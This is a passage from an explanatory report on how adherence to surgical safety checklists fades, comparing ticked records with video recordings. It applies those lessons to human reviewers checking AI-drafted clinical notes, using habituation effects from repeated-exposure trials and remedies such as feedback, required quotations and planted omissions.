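In surgery, researchers can check the records against video. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, analysed 45 operations in a Copenhagen operating room that records sound and pictures. The hospital's version of the WHO checklist had 28 items, which a nurse ticked off on a computer. The researchers counted an item as done only if someone said it aloud at the right stage:

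| Stage | Items ticked in the record | Items heard on the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Before the anaesthetic (15 items) | 80% | 40% |
| Before the first cut (8 items) | 95% | 47% |
| Before the patient leaves (5 items) | 92% | 57% |
| Whole checklist | 89% | 47% |

Staff may have checked some of the unspoken items silently, as when a nurse reads the patient's allergies on the screen. That would make the records less misleading, although the list exists partly so that the whole team hears the answers. Silent checks are less likely to explain the discrepancy at the end of the operation, where the records show a final pause in 93 per cent of operations but the recordings show a pause in only 80 per cent.

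The records for the first stage also fell into two groups. In one group, staff ticked 12 of the 15 items in all 31 records. In the other 14 records, they never ticked five of the items, including the risk of heavy bleeding and the anaesthesia machine check. Differences between patients are unlikely to produce this pattern. Staff seem more likely to have ticked or skipped items in blocks, although Møller and colleagues did not test that explanation.

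Other hospitals have similar gaps between reported and observed checklist use. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes an American hospital that reported 97.6 per cent compliance with its checklist, but researchers using audio recordings found that teams had carried it out precisely in 73.6 per cent of cases. The researchers' standard may have been stricter, so staff did not necessarily make false records. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013), which covers 294 operations in the UK, also contrasts high rates in hospital audits with the weaker performance suggested by direct observation.

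Whether a team starts the checklist is a poor guide to how well it does the checks. The review *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* found that teams started the list in more than 90 per cent of cases, but the share they completed varied widely between studies. Teams performed the final stage worst. *Remote assessment of real world surgical safety checklist*, which analysed 7,243 recorded operations at seven North American centres, found a pause before the first cut in 98.4 per cent of them and a discussion at the end in only 62.3 per cent.

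These studies are good evidence that people tick items they have not checked aloud, but weak evidence of fading. Each study measured teams only once, and a team that skips half the items today may have skipped them from the start. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital and attributed it to how the hospital had introduced the list.

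*Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) summarises a recent Belgian study by Rennie and colleagues that used video of 212 operations on blood vessels. Teams again did less than they reported, and more experienced surgeons were less likely to complete the checklist. Turley and Brindle say the cause may be habitual use that degrades into ticking boxes. But the study compared different surgeons and did not follow the same ones over time. The experienced surgeons may instead have trained before the checklist existed and never accepted it.

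### Looking without noticing

A recording can show that nobody mentioned an item, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the person who answered was paying attention. Møller and colleagues found that an average of 76 per cent of the people in the room had stopped their other tasks during the checklist, but someone who has stopped may still be thinking about something else. Likewise, an investigator can't tell from the Delta first officer's wrong answer about the flaps whether he looked and saw what he expected or did not look at all.

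Reviewers who use on-screen prompts could have the same problem. A message such as "Check for missing safety information" might make a reviewer stop and think on the first day but go unnoticed by the hundredth note. Researchers call it alert fatigue when people respond less to warnings after seeing many of them.

People may also have good reasons for ignoring warnings. On notes from commercial scribes, for instance, most of the fact-checking pipeline's flags would probably count as false alarms, so a doctor who dismissed most of them after a month might have learned how often they were wrong. More accurate flags would help this doctor, but a brighter colour or new wording probably would not. Changing the colour or wording could help a doctor who has stopped noticing the message, while better accuracy might not.

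### What a single session can't measure

Most of the experiments on reviewers described so far were short. The developers looking for security flaws reviewed one piece of code, and the physicians editing AI-drafted messages saw 18 of them. These studies can show how people respond to a new aid, but a clinic needs to know how they respond after months of use.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, explain why an algorithm's effect on people's decisions can change with repeated use. They examined 274 randomised trials in which an algorithm helped people make decisions, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They defined four effects that a longer trial could separate.

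In an invented example, a clinic divides its reviewers into four random groups and measures what share of the omissions each group catches in week 12:

| Reviewers' experience of a completeness prompt | Omissions caught in week 12 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 30% |
| See it for the first time in week 12 | 50% |
| Have had it since week 1 | 38% |
| Had it until week 11, then lost it | 24% |

The *immediate effect* is the difference between reviewers who have just received the prompt and those who have never had it, or 50 − 30 = 20 percentage points. This is roughly what a single-session trial measures. The *habituation effect* compares long-term users with new users, which gives 38 − 50 = −12 points. The *global effect* compares long-term users with people who never had the prompt (38 − 30 = 8 points), and it equals the sum of the other two:

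global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

8 = 20 + (−12)

In this example, the prompt is still worth having, but a single session would make it look two and a half times as useful as it is. The *skilling effect* is the difference between reviewers who have lost the prompt and reviewers who never had it, here 24 − 30 = −6 points. A negative figure would mean that reviewers had come to rely on the prompt and read less carefully without it, which would matter if the software stopped working.

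Habituation can also help. Reviewers might learn which flags deserve attention, so a prompt that slowed everyone down in the first session could become useful by the third month. A short trial would then underestimate the prompt's value.

Wang and Baiocchi show that a trial can give biased results if the prompt appears on a random half of each reviewer's notes. A reviewer who has become dependent on the prompt will do badly on the notes without it. If reviewers caught 38 per cent of omissions with the prompt and 24 per cent without it, but would have caught 30 per cent had they never used it, the trial would measure a benefit of 14 points when the real benefit was 8.

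One way to test for fading is to give some reviewers the prompt throughout, give others none, and have the rest start or stop using it at different times. The groups can then be compared within the same week, so a change in the AI scribe or the mix of patients affects all of them. However, each group is smaller, which makes the estimates less precise. BetterBirth had a comparison group at both of its measurements, but nobody started the programme at 12 months, so its results can't separate habituation from the end of coaching.

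Wang and Baiocchi's method is for a fixed algorithm that recommends one decision. A language model doesn't fit those conditions if it lists several missing facts and its maker updates it every few months. Wang and Baiocchi say the same ideas apply, but a trial of such a system would also have to separate changes in the reviewers from changes in the model.

### Keeping the checks useful

Continuing support is the remedy with the best evidence, though most of that evidence concerns whether people carry out the steps. Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes*, found that more frequent coaching in BetterBirth was associated with better adherence but not with better outcomes for mothers and babies. Most clinics also couldn't provide forty-odd visits in eight months for a documentation checklist, but they could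 more easily copy Michigan's monthly figures. A clinic could tell its reviewers each month which omissions they had missed and what those omissions had led to.

Reintroducing a neglected list can work too. ECRI (2014), a patient-safety organisation, describes how a children's hospital raised adherence to its surgical checklist from 30 to 96 per cent of operations over two years. Staff helped to adapt the list, and the hospital clarified each item and standardised how teams should carry it out. The hospital had originally expected surgeons to lead the checklist but had never specified their role. The checklist had never been widely used there, so the low adherence was not a case of fading, and some of what looks like fading elsewhere may have the same explanation.

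Software can make items harder to skip. In *Increasing Completion Rate and Benefits of Checklists*, surgeons confirmed each item in an app on smart glasses. All 15 teams with the glasses confirmed the correct side of the body, compared with 1 of 20 teams working from memory and 6 of 12 using a wall poster. The groups were small, and novelty might explain part of the result because these were early trials of a new device. Surgeons can also confirm an item without checking it, just as nurses can tick one.

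Putting a list on a screen is not enough. In the Belgian study, teams covered fewer items with an electronic checklist than with a paper one, although the format made no significant difference to how well they communicated. Boeing's electronic checklist can sense switches, but software for reviewing notes can only partly imitate this. The software can detect that the allergy field is empty, but not whether "none known" is true. The simulator studies of electronic checklists suggested that people may also stop checking for themselves when a display does it for them.

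Turley and Brindle favour continuous video with prompt feedback, partly because staff may forget about a camera more easily than about a person with a clipboard. The equivalent for document review would be a log of which parts of the note and transcript a reviewer opened. Such a log could reveal that a reviewer ticked ten items in four seconds, but not that a reviewer scrolled through the transcript without reading it.

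Requiring a quotation is a stronger check than requiring a tick. A reviewer who has to copy the words that record the patient's allergies can't do so if the note doesn't mention them, and a colleague can verify the answer in seconds. Quoting works less well when the answer is "not stated in source", because there are no words to quote. It also takes longer, so it makes most sense for a few critical items. If the software offers to find the quotation, the reviewer may start to approve it without reading it.

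The case for shorter lists is reasonable, but the evidence from surgery is thin. In Copenhagen, teams covered 57 per cent of the five items in the final stage, a larger share than of the 15 in the first, but that figure leaves out nine operations that skipped the final stage. Counting those as zero lowers the share to about 46 per cent, much the same as for the eight items before the first incision. A short list can do worse than a longer, better-timed one if it comes when everyone wants to leave.

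Changing the items or their order might stop reviewers from answering by habit, but none of the programmes described here tested this. It also has drawbacks, because reviewers who know the order of a list can notice when they have skipped something, and a clinic can compare months only if the items stay the same. Removing items that never reveal an omission and adding items for things reviewers have recently missed seems safer than shuffling the list for its own sake.

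Planted omissions would test whether reviewers notice a gap, which logs and recordings don't show. A clinic could remove a known fact from a few notes, see who caught it, and tell the reviewers the result the same day. The case for this rests on reasoning and on the general value of feedback in Michigan, not on a trial with reviewers of AI output. Someone would have to correct every altered note before it reached the patient's record. Fox and colleagues also found it hard to remove a fact cleanly when they built their test notes.

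A clinic might need more planted omissions than it expects. It would need about 93 in each of the two periods it compared to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 70 to 50 per cent. One reviewer who saw one altered note each working day would take more than four months to complete the first period. Ten reviewers working at the same rate could complete it in two weeks, but their combined results would show only whether the group's detection rate had fallen, not which reviewers were missing more omissions.
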